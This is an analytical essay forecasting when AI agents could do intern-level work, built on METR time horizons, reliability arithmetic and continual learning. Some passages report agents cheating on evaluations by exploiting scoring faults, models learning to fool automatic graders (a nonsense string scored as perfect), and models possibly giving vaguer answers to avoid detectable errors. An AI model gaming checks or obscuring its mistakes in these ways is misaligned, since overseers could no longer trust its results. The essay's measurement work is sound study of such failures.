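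Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a chart in which Todd estimates that the most powerful models available in late 2026 can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's own index of its models' test scores, not from timed tasks. Going from 16 hours to 30 or 40 takes 0.9 to 1.3 doublings. Over the eight months from March to November, that is one doubling every six to nine months, much slower than the year before. The pace was faster if the models came out some months before the chart, but even slower if Mythos's true figure was well above 16 hours.

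### From a doubling time to a date

After *n* doublings, a time horizon is 2ⁿ times as long as it was. To date a target, one works out how many doublings separate it from the current horizon and multiplies by the time each doubling takes:

years needed = log₂(target length ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in years.

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours in mid-March 2026 and the target is a task that takes a person 167 hours, about a working month. The target is 10.4 times as long, and log₂(10.4) is 3.38, so agents need 3.38 doublings. At four months per doubling, they would reach the target in about 13.5 months, in spring 2027.

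The table below repeats the calculation for a 24-hour task (three working days, like the manager's job with the coding test) and a 2,000-hour task (a working year). It uses doubling times of 89 days (METR's figure for models since 2024), four months (a round number close to METR's figure since 2023) and seven months (METR's long-run figure). The results illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

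| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (three working days) | 0.58 | May 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.38 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.97 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |

The choice of growth rate matters much more for targets far beyond the current time horizon than for those close to it. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

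In 2025 Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of forecast, and expected that agents would reach a time horizon of more than 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The table gives an earlier date even at seven months per doubling, because by March 2026 agents were already well ahead of the seven-month trend.

They also argued that large measurement errors would have a limited effect on the forecast. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, agents would need another 3.3 doublings to reach any given target, which would take about ten months at the fastest rate in the table and nearly two years at the slowest. This is a good reason to use the method for distant targets. It is less reassuring for an intern's tasks, which take days, because a two-year error is much larger than the remaining time the formula is supposed to estimate.

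All the dates in the first row have already passed. If the extrapolation is right, the best agents of late 2026 should complete about half of the METR-style tasks that take a person three days. The Time Horizon 1.1 tasks can't confirm this because they can barely measure anything that long.

### Weak points in the measurement

To estimate the 50% point accurately, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do almost all of it. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. An estimate in that range depends on a handful of the hardest tasks, and replacing two or three of them could change it substantially.

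METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and it estimated how long the other 26 would take. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, because a skilled programmer must be paid for a day or more per attempt and may still fail. The part of the scale most relevant to a three-day job is therefore based largely on estimates.

Even with better-measured tasks, the estimate for a single model is very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5's interval runs from just under three hours to just over twelve, a factor of 4.3, which is about eight months of progress if the length doubles every four months. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's value, because a task that is unusually easy or hard for its length shifts all the models' values in the same direction.

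*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports them on this. METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known and ignores failed attempts, which were nearly half of all attempts on the longer tasks in the original study (272 of 558). Including failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28–47%, presumably because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

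ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical professional. Correcting this would raise the time estimates for long tasks but not for short ones, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

#### Cheating

An agent cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches for cheating with software and by hand, and several people review suspicious attempts before it settles the scores. In June 2026 METR calculated three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and said the figures were not robust.

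An invented example shows how far apart such values can be. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%. If it discards the attempts with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and if it counts them as successes, the rate is 60%. With the same *β* as before, the time horizons are about 10, 16 and 26 hours.

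Counting cheating as failure may understate an agent's ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. But someone who wants to delegate work gets nothing from a faked result and may not notice it, so the lowest of the three figures seems the right one for estimating when agents could work like interns.

#### The period behind the doubling time

The doubling time depends on the period chosen. In METR's revised series, it is 196 days for models since 2019 (with the original values for the oldest ones), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The revised series includes only 11 models that were the best available when they came out, so a trend line starting in 2024 is based on even fewer.

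Such short-period figures can change quickly. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, using newer models and the revised tasks, METR calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the two years together, shorter than his figure for either year.

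The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of test. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the people who estimated how long the SWE-bench problems take had underestimated the easier ones, which would exaggerate the growth.

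Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to distrust the 89-day figure in particular. He dropped METR's assumption that a task gets steadily harder for an AI with each doubling of the time a human needs, and instead estimated the tasks' difficulty from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumed. So going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AIs than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

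GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about six minutes. A trend that begins in 2024 therefore crosses most of this easy stretch, which partly explains its steepness. The models of 2025 were already past it. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the revised time horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one about every 113 days. These are only two uncertain measurements, but they suggest that growth stayed fast on harder tasks, though slightly slower than one doubling every 89 days. Four months seems the most defensible of the three rates for a short extrapolation, but Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours is a reason to take the slower rate seriously too.

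### What has to hold for the line to date an intern

These estimates assume that the trend will continue. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. But a curve that later levels off would look almost the same as an exponential in its early part, so forecasters can't tell from the data where the levelling would begin. To argue that the trend will continue, they have to look at the causes of progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, although it was not confident of this, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Twelve months of growth at either of the faster rates would be enough to reach the month-long task in the table, but the year-long task would take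 longer at any of the rates.

Human time also has to be a good measure of difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. On this view, a straight line on METR's chart doesn't prove that AI is improving at a steady rate, because a doubling from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller advance than one from ten hours to twenty. The objection is sound, but it weakens claims about general capability more than it weakens a forecast of when agents will finish three-day tasks, which requires only that the horizon in hours keeps growing as it has. Unequal steps can still mislead a forecaster, as Fithian's flat stretch shows, because growth could slow if difficulty rose unusually fast over some range of longer tasks.

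A more practical difficulty is deciding whose time to use. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. That comparison is about right for an intern in her first week. By her sixth month she would need far less time for the same repair, so the agent's apparent advantage over her would be smaller.

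Finally, the extrapolation assumes that software tasks are representative of the rest of the job. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the analysis to other work, including computer use, time horizons grew at broadly similar rates but from very different levels. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Making up a tenfold difference takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. METR noted in March 2025 that agents that could write programs still couldn't reliably handle remote executive assistance.

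Results can also differ within AI research. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A line through those two figures suggests that the agents would complete half of the tasks that take a person a little over two hours. Starting the formula from two hours in October 2026, with a doubling time of four months, moves the predicted date for 24-hour tasks from May 2026 to about the end of 2027.

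Part of this gap may come from whose working time the estimates measure. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its systems well, then by METR's factor of 5 to 18, a task that takes them two hours would take an outsider 10 to 36 hours, which is close to METR's and Todd's estimates for the best models. The factor comes from a small set of software repairs, so this calculation is rough. Naam, who finds an even larger gap at 80% success, thinks the messiness of real work explains much of it.

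The formula also needs a target task length, and the word "intern" doesn't specify one. Three working days suits OpenAI's research intern, while a working month is closer to Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker. An intern's 2,000-hour working year consists of hundreds of shorter tasks, most of which other people could do separately, so it would not count as a single year-long task under METR's definition. An agent with a time horizon of a few days might be able to do most of these tasks one at a time. Whether it could hold the job depends on how often it fails and what it remembers from one task to the next, neither of which a time horizon measures.

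## Reliability: from a working demonstration to a dependable worker

Around 2014, Karpathy rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo self-driving car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he told Patel that self-driving was still "not even near done". He will consider it done when it works on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Demonstrations go back to 1986, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads.

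Karpathy calls the work of turning a demonstration into a product the "march of nines". Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as in going from 90% success to 99%. He says a typical demonstration works about 90% of the time, which is the first nine. In his experience, every further nine takes the same amount of work, though it prevents fewer failures. Over 1,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only nine. He guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, which works out to one every 20 to 30 months.

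This experience left him "very unimpressed by demos", especially prepared ones. He thinks slightly better of demos he can try himself.

He didn't say what his percentages were percentages of, and it makes a large difference. A car that drives 99% of its ten-minute trips without a mistake drives only about 55% of its ten-hour days without one, because a ten-hour day is 60 such trips in a row.

### How small failure rates add up

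Office work has the same problem. Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a job right, and its chance of success at each step doesn't depend on the others. At 99% per step, it finishes the job 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. The three-day job with the coding test took several hundred rounds. Over 300 steps, the agent would finish 5% of the time at 99% per step and 74% of the time at 99.9%.

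Real agents do better than this suggests, because many mistakes are harmless or easy to repair. The agent in that example noticed that a training run had crashed and restarted it. So the steps that matter here are those where the agent makes a mistake and never fixes it.

The Oxford researcher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's results. Instead of counting steps, he assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

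S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the time horizon at 50% success. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *h* as the half-life. Solving it for the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* gives

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should therefore manage 80% success on tasks of about 5.2 hours, but 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

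Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do a day's work is less reliable on a two-day task. The model also explains why METR originally found almost the same doubling time at 80% success (213 days) as at 50% (212 days). If the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, the horizons at all success rates double in that time.

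### The model against METR's figures

Ord had one good comparison for his model in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. His model gives 19 minutes at 80%, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. His model fits later AI models much worse.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
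|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

The newer agents fail on fairly short tasks far more often than the model predicts. For a 70-minute task, the model predicts a failure rate of 6.5% for Opus 4.6, while METR's curve gives 20%, about three times as high.

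Part of the mismatch comes from how METR draws the curve. It reads the 80% horizon off the same curve that gives the 50% horizon, rather than measuring it separately. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. These failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, which brings the ratio between them much closer to Ord's. But the original failures were real, and an employer would have to deal with them.

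Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. Some tasks listed as 30 minutes must therefore take much longer, and agents that fail them appear less reliable on short tasks than they are. A rough correction gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio rises to 0.17 but is still only about half what Ord's model predicts.

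In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, with little change over the years. People had a *k* of about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

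With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under the original model. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to Mythos's 50% and 80% horizons (16 hours and 3 hours 6 minutes) gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

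#### Does an agent become safer as it goes along?

A falling failure rate would help someone delegating a long task, because an agent that had worked for hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. But METR's curves can't establish that the rate falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent well and half suit it badly, and its failure rate is constant within each task. The agent soon fails many of the unsuitable tasks, so those it is still getting right after several hours are mostly the suitable ones. Its average failure rate across all tasks therefore falls with length, even though the rate within each task stays the same. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

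Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a constant, falling or even rising failure rate within tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length, as long as the curve is as flat as most of METR's. Distinguishing these possibilities requires running the same agent on the same task several times. An analysis that Zhao cites found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. On Zhao's model, a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter, however much the tasks differ, and a falling rate would shorten it further.

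So the repeated runs don't support the idea that agents become safer as they go along. Zhao's results for five leading models in METR's older data instead suggest that errors build up. However, his method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the result disappears in the newer data when he uses only the tasks that people were actually timed on. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

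### What a nine costs in months

Ord's constant-rate model turns the march of nines into a schedule. The 90% horizon is 0.152*h* and the 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*. To go from 90% to 99% on tasks of the same length, an agent needs a 50% horizon 10.5 times as long:

log₂(0.152 ÷ 0.0145) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

That takes about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about two years if it doubles every seven. Each later nine takes almost exactly as long, which agrees with Karpathy's rule. The two-year figure also falls within the 20 to 30 months per nine that he recalled from Tesla, but this may be a coincidence, since he was describing one company's work on a single task.

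The table applies the schedule to a task that takes a person three working days, starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in mid-March 2026. The dates only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Success rate on a 24-hour task | 50% horizon needed | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| 80% | 75 hours | December 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | 158 hours | April 2027 | Early 2028 |
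| 99% | 1,655 hours | June 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 99.9% | 16,600 hours | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

Two forecasters can therefore agree about the trend and still give dates more than three years apart at the faster rate, or five and a half at the slower one, if one would accept an agent that gets half of these jobs right and the other insists on 99.9%.

These dates are probably too early for high success rates, since agents fail short tasks more often than the model predicts. With *k* at 0.6, each additional nine takes about 5.6 doublings (23 months at the faster rate) instead of 3.4. The date for 99% then moves from June 2028 to autumn 2029. The dates also still depend on the assumption that METR's software tasks are representative of the job.

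### Is an office agent like a self-driving car?

Patel raised several objections to Karpathy's analogy. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, so that a car could interpret someone waving from the road. Language models already have much of this. Using them for a new kind of work might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

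Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed. He accepted that language models are more general than driving software, and that a special-purpose system can be harder to build because it can't draw on a larger project. But he thought that language models were still fallible and had many gaps, and that nobody knew exactly how much they could do without further work. He also thought software engineering was in some ways a much harder problem than driving, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

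They agreed more about the economics. Every additional self-driving car has to be built, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. Karpathy said that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world", so he expected agents to spread faster than cars. He still expected delays from law, insurance and public resistance, and wondered what the office equivalent of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be.

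The most important comparison between self-driving cars and coding agents is how much harm their mistakes can do. Karpathy argued that failures in serious software are as harmful as failures on the road, since one security flaw can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel found this interesting because people often treat the harm from failure as the special reason cars took so long. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years of a programmer's work, and the mistake that goes with it, in much less time.

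Karpathy's examples are convincing for code that goes straight into a bank's systems, but less so for an intern's work, because companies don't normally let interns release such code without review. He said himself that mistakes are less serious in many jobs, and in what he calls vibe coding, where someone lets an AI write a program and hardly looks at the code. Someone can correct a wrong paragraph in a draft report, whereas passengers in a self-driving car can't review each turn in advance or undo a collision.

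Human reliability is also a lower bar in office work than in driving. According to the graph Ord used, METR's professionals succeeded at only about half of the tasks that take around an hour and a half. Their success rate declined slowly after that and was still above 20% at 12 hours, compared with the 6% that a constant failure rate would imply. These were outsiders attempting unfamiliar tasks, so the figures probably understate how reliable an employee is at her own job. Still, most interns could not reach 99% reliability on three-day assignments. For an agent that works under review, 80% or 90% seems a more reasonable target, and according to the table, agents would reach it one to three years before they reach 99%.

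### Checking and retrying

Review is only a solution if it is cheap. Suppose a job would take a manager *T* hours, checking the agent's result takes her *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If her check always catches a failure, and she then does the job herself, delegating takes her on average

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T* hours.

This saves her time only if *c* is less than *p* × *T*. For an eight-hour job and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, she saves time if checking takes less than 6.4 hours. At 50%, the limit is four hours. If the only way to check the result is to do the work again, *c* equals *T* and she can't save time at any success rate.

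Code that comes with good tests is therefore much easier to delegate than a literature review, where a proper check means reading the literature. Checks can also miss mistakes. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that he expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with the leading models, as well as mistakes that a non-specialist can't detect. He suspected that newer models were partly getting better at avoiding *detectable* mistakes, by giving vaguer answers that are harder to prove wrong. If so, *c* rises as answers become more polished.

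The manager could also stop checking. Suppose, using invented figures, that her check takes one hour, the job takes eight, and an undetected failure would take her 100 hours to repair. Skipping the check then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than about 98.9% of the time. If the repair would take only 20 hours, about 92% is enough. No single level of reliability therefore makes an agent equivalent to an intern, because the level needed depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone would find it.

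A quick check also allows retrying, which seems an easy way to make an agent more reliable. If an automatic test always recognises a correct result, an agent with a 50% chance of success per attempt succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time and within seven more than 99% of the time.

Agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Zhao reports that Fithian and his co-author found that all of an agent's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the rest on any attempt, three attempts would raise the share it solved at least once to 62.5%, and no number of attempts would raise it above two-thirds.

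Retrying also means paying for failed attempts, which becomes expensive as tasks get longer. The interactive model *The Half-Life Tax* compares what a successful result costs from an agent and from a person. The person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's rises faster and faster. In Ord's first model, an agent needs two attempts on average to complete a task as long as its 50% horizon, and 16 to complete one four times as long. With *k* at 0.6, it needs only about five for the longer task.

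Frequent checks reduce this waste. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a 24-hour job 35% of the time, so each success takes about 68 hours of attempted work. If somebody can check the result after each eight-hour stage, and the agent repeats only the stage that failed, the total falls to about 34 hours. However, the manager then has to check three stages instead of one finished job, and many jobs have no natural point at which someone can judge a half-finished result.

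### The people behind the system

Companies can also make a service more reliable by letting people take over when the software fails. Karpathy described "elaborate teleoperation centers" behind self-driving cars, with more human involvement than passengers might expect. "We haven't actually removed the person," he told Patel, "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system, so his remarks are weak evidence about how often anyone intervenes.

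The evidence for personal AI assistants is more direct. In autumn 2026 CNBC reported that Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo, which sell them, increasingly rely on human workers for tasks their software can't do reliably, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. The software can handle online research and simple digital errands, but it struggles with phone calls and anything that needs common sense about the physical world.

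Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who runs Dazzle, described a customer who wanted a new roof, a repair to a broken window and a glass top for a table. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and began evaluating whether the table top would fit the window, before a human worker noticed and took over. Duckbill lets other developers connect their software to its network of workers, who receive the task in small pieces. Wajo's workers make phone calls and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated programs out.

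Wajo's chief executive argued that customers will abandon agents that can't finish the job, and that combining AI with people gets the work done. That is a sensible way to run a business, but it makes the product's success rate poor evidence of how reliable the agent is on its own. Suppose a service handles 1,000 errands a day and completes 990, including 100 that its staff had to rescue. Its customers see 99% reliability, while the agent alone managed at most 89%. If each rescue takes 15 minutes, the company needs about three full-time workers for them. If the agent failed a tenth as often, the rescues would take less than half of one worker's day.

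Customers may not know that human workers are involved. If they think they are dealing only with a machine, they might share things they wouldn't tell a stranger, and a worker who takes over the task may see what they shared. Dazzle and Duckbill say they vet their workers.

Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* describes similar services that now operate through WhatsApp, where replies may come from an AI agent, a human assistant or both. One user's assistant found a tax notice in his email, asked for his login details and dealt with it. Another user, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. He ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund and a delivery worker who begged him to stop the AI from phoning every minute. He had to escalate to get the calls stopped.

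## Learning on the job

A human assistant who once booked three couriers for the same parcel would probably never do it again. A language-model agent has no dependable way to carry such a lesson from one job to the next. Karpathy's list of gaps includes this missing ability, called continual learning.

Patel came to see this as the main obstacle after trying to automate part of his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent probably over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post, and help him write essays passage by passage. These tasks are short and consist entirely of text, so they should suit a language model better than most office work. Patel rated the results five out of ten, which he still found impressive. But the tools didn't improve with practice, and rewriting their instructions produced nothing like the improvement he had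 seen in his human editors. The editors had noticed many small things for themselves and thought hard about what the audience liked. He concluded that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.

Patel compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new pupil, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel thinks no notes could ever be good enough, yet users have to teach a language model this way.

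Zvi was less sure in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the teacher can send in the same pupil in the same state as often as he likes, and the pupil can build tools. He was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone essentially perfectly, though not with a language model alone. That may well be true, but it would be an engineering project, worth the effort for a task that someone repeats thousands of times. Much of an assistant's work changes from week to week. Zvi himself said that so much effort wouldn't yet be a good use of Patel's time.

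Patel's argument for even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job by 2032 is brief. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but he reasoned that seven years is a long time in AI, since seven years earlier OpenAI had only just released GPT-1. He had no measured trend in continual learning to extend, unlike the one for METR's time horizons. Zvi was inclined to bet against both this date and Patel's 2028 date for tax returns, apparently because he expected both abilities sooner. He wanted to settle the details of the 2032 bet first.

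### Where a manager's correction can go

Suppose the manager from the three-day job reads the agent's draft on Wednesday and finds that it blames one of the data changes for a half-point drop in the score. She tells it that half a point means nothing on this test, and that it should repeat a comparison three times before blaming anything. Her reason is that scores vary by about a point between identical runs. Her advice also has limits she doesn't mention. She wouldn't want three runs if each took a week, or if the score had fallen by twenty points.

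*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents that work through related assignments, has a compact formula for what can happen to such a correction:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ).

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *s* is whatever the agent's software stores outside the weights, *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the procedure that updates *θ* and *s*. In most current agents, *θ* stays the same and only *s* changes.

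#### The context window

What the manager says stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so the agent can follow it. For example, when Patel used a model to help with his essays, the first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, but after he rewrote one and showed it the result, it could suggest a good next paragraph. It lost that understanding of his style when the session ended.

One proposed way for an agent to learn on the job is to never end its session. A developer who had worked on the problem for almost three years recommended this in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, but listed three obstacles: context windows are too short, long ones are expensive because each new token costs more as the preceding text grows, and extra text hardly helps after the first few examples.

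The first two obstacles are partly a matter of money. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute, an intern would produce about 2.9 million tokens of thinking in a twelve-week placement. Holding them in working memory would take about 0.9 terabytes per intern with the version of Llama 3 for which Patel gave figures. Newer designs can reduce the cost. For example, Karpathy mentioned to Patel that DeepSeek's v3.2 model uses sparse attention, in which the model consults only part of the earlier text at each step. The third obstacle is more serious, because a longer context window doesn't help an agent that can't make good use of its contents.

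#### Session summaries

When the context window fills up, a coding agent such as Claude Code can summarise the session and continue from the summary. Patel found that the agent would then often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The same could happen to the manager's correction. If the summary keeps "run three times" but omits the reason, which is that identical runs vary, an agent short of time on Thursday may cut the repeats as a waste.

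Zvi had run into this too and found it very annoying. He suggested writing the reason in a code comment beside the line it explains, where the agent will see it before changing anything. He didn't yet know whether that worked. This is a sensible habit for programmers, but it can't be used for judgements that aren't about code, such as which moment of an interview makes a good clip.

#### Files and retrieval

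If the manager puts the rule about three runs in a file, the agent will have it at the start of next month's session. But the agent may then repeat a week-long training run three times, or dismiss a half-point drop on a different test where that is a large drop. The manager can add exceptions as these problems arise, but the file gets longer and its rules begin to conflict.

Zvi would store examples as well as rules. If a model can pick up Patel's style from a few paragraphs of his writing, then loading past drafts with his corrections at the start of every session should save him from starting over. This seems the most promising of the low-effort methods, since an example can show preferences that its author couldn't put into words.

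Once the notes outgrow the window, the software can keep them in a database and search it for passages that resemble the new job, a method called retrieval. The search will find the manager's note when the next job mentions the coding test. It probably won't find the note when she asks whether a new email template gets faster replies from customers, although the same lesson about small differences applies. A person who had understood the lesson would apply it without searching for it.

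#### Fine-tuning on feedback

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which changes its weights. With reinforcement learning, the model learns very little from each attempt. Karpathy described a model that makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and when only 3% of attempts pass, it carries about 0.19 bits on average. By contrast, the manager told the agent in two sentences which step was wrong and what to do instead.

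One correction is also only one example, so a model trained on it might learn the wrong lesson, such as to run everything three times or to write shorter reports. New training can damage old skills too. Researchers described this problem, now called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, but replied to Patel that this kind of training differs from human learning only in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are less reliable than people at checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for fooling the check, and they learn less from each example. He thought they were improving at both, and that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems if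 someone turned it into an easy product.

Karpathy sees a difference in kind between how people and models learn. He told Patel that people don't really use reinforcement learning for intellectual work. They don't make hundreds of attempts, he said, and when they find a solution, they review which parts of their work were good. If Greenblatt is right, steady improvement of existing methods could close the gap, but Karpathy thinks it will take perhaps three to five more major changes to the training methods.

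Karpathy also gave an example of an automatic check failing badly. Researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and had a second language model mark the solutions. The marks suddenly jumped to 100% because the solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the marking model happened to score as perfect. Developers can train the marker to reject that string, but the new marker will have other weak spots. Greenblatt evidently picked the right problem, but this example makes it look harder than "a matter of degree" suggests.

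#### Frequent retraining and a nightly update

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects continual learning to be crude at first. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model again every week, and later every day, on data that comes increasingly from real work. He calls the early 2027 version "janky", and in the scenario better methods replace it by the middle of the year. His own date, the end of 2028, depends on his expectation that AI will speed up the research.

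Under such a scheme, the manager's correction could be in the model's weights within a week. But if the developer trains one model for all its customers, the model would also apply her rule about half a point to teams for whom it is wrong. Training on everyone's data suits lessons that hold everywhere, such as how to use a popular accounting program.

Karpathy says he builds up something like a context window during the day, and his brain distils some of it into its weights while he sleeps. Language models have no such phase. He proposes having a model review the day's events, think them through, generate practice examples and train on them, possibly changing only a small set of weights that belongs to one user.

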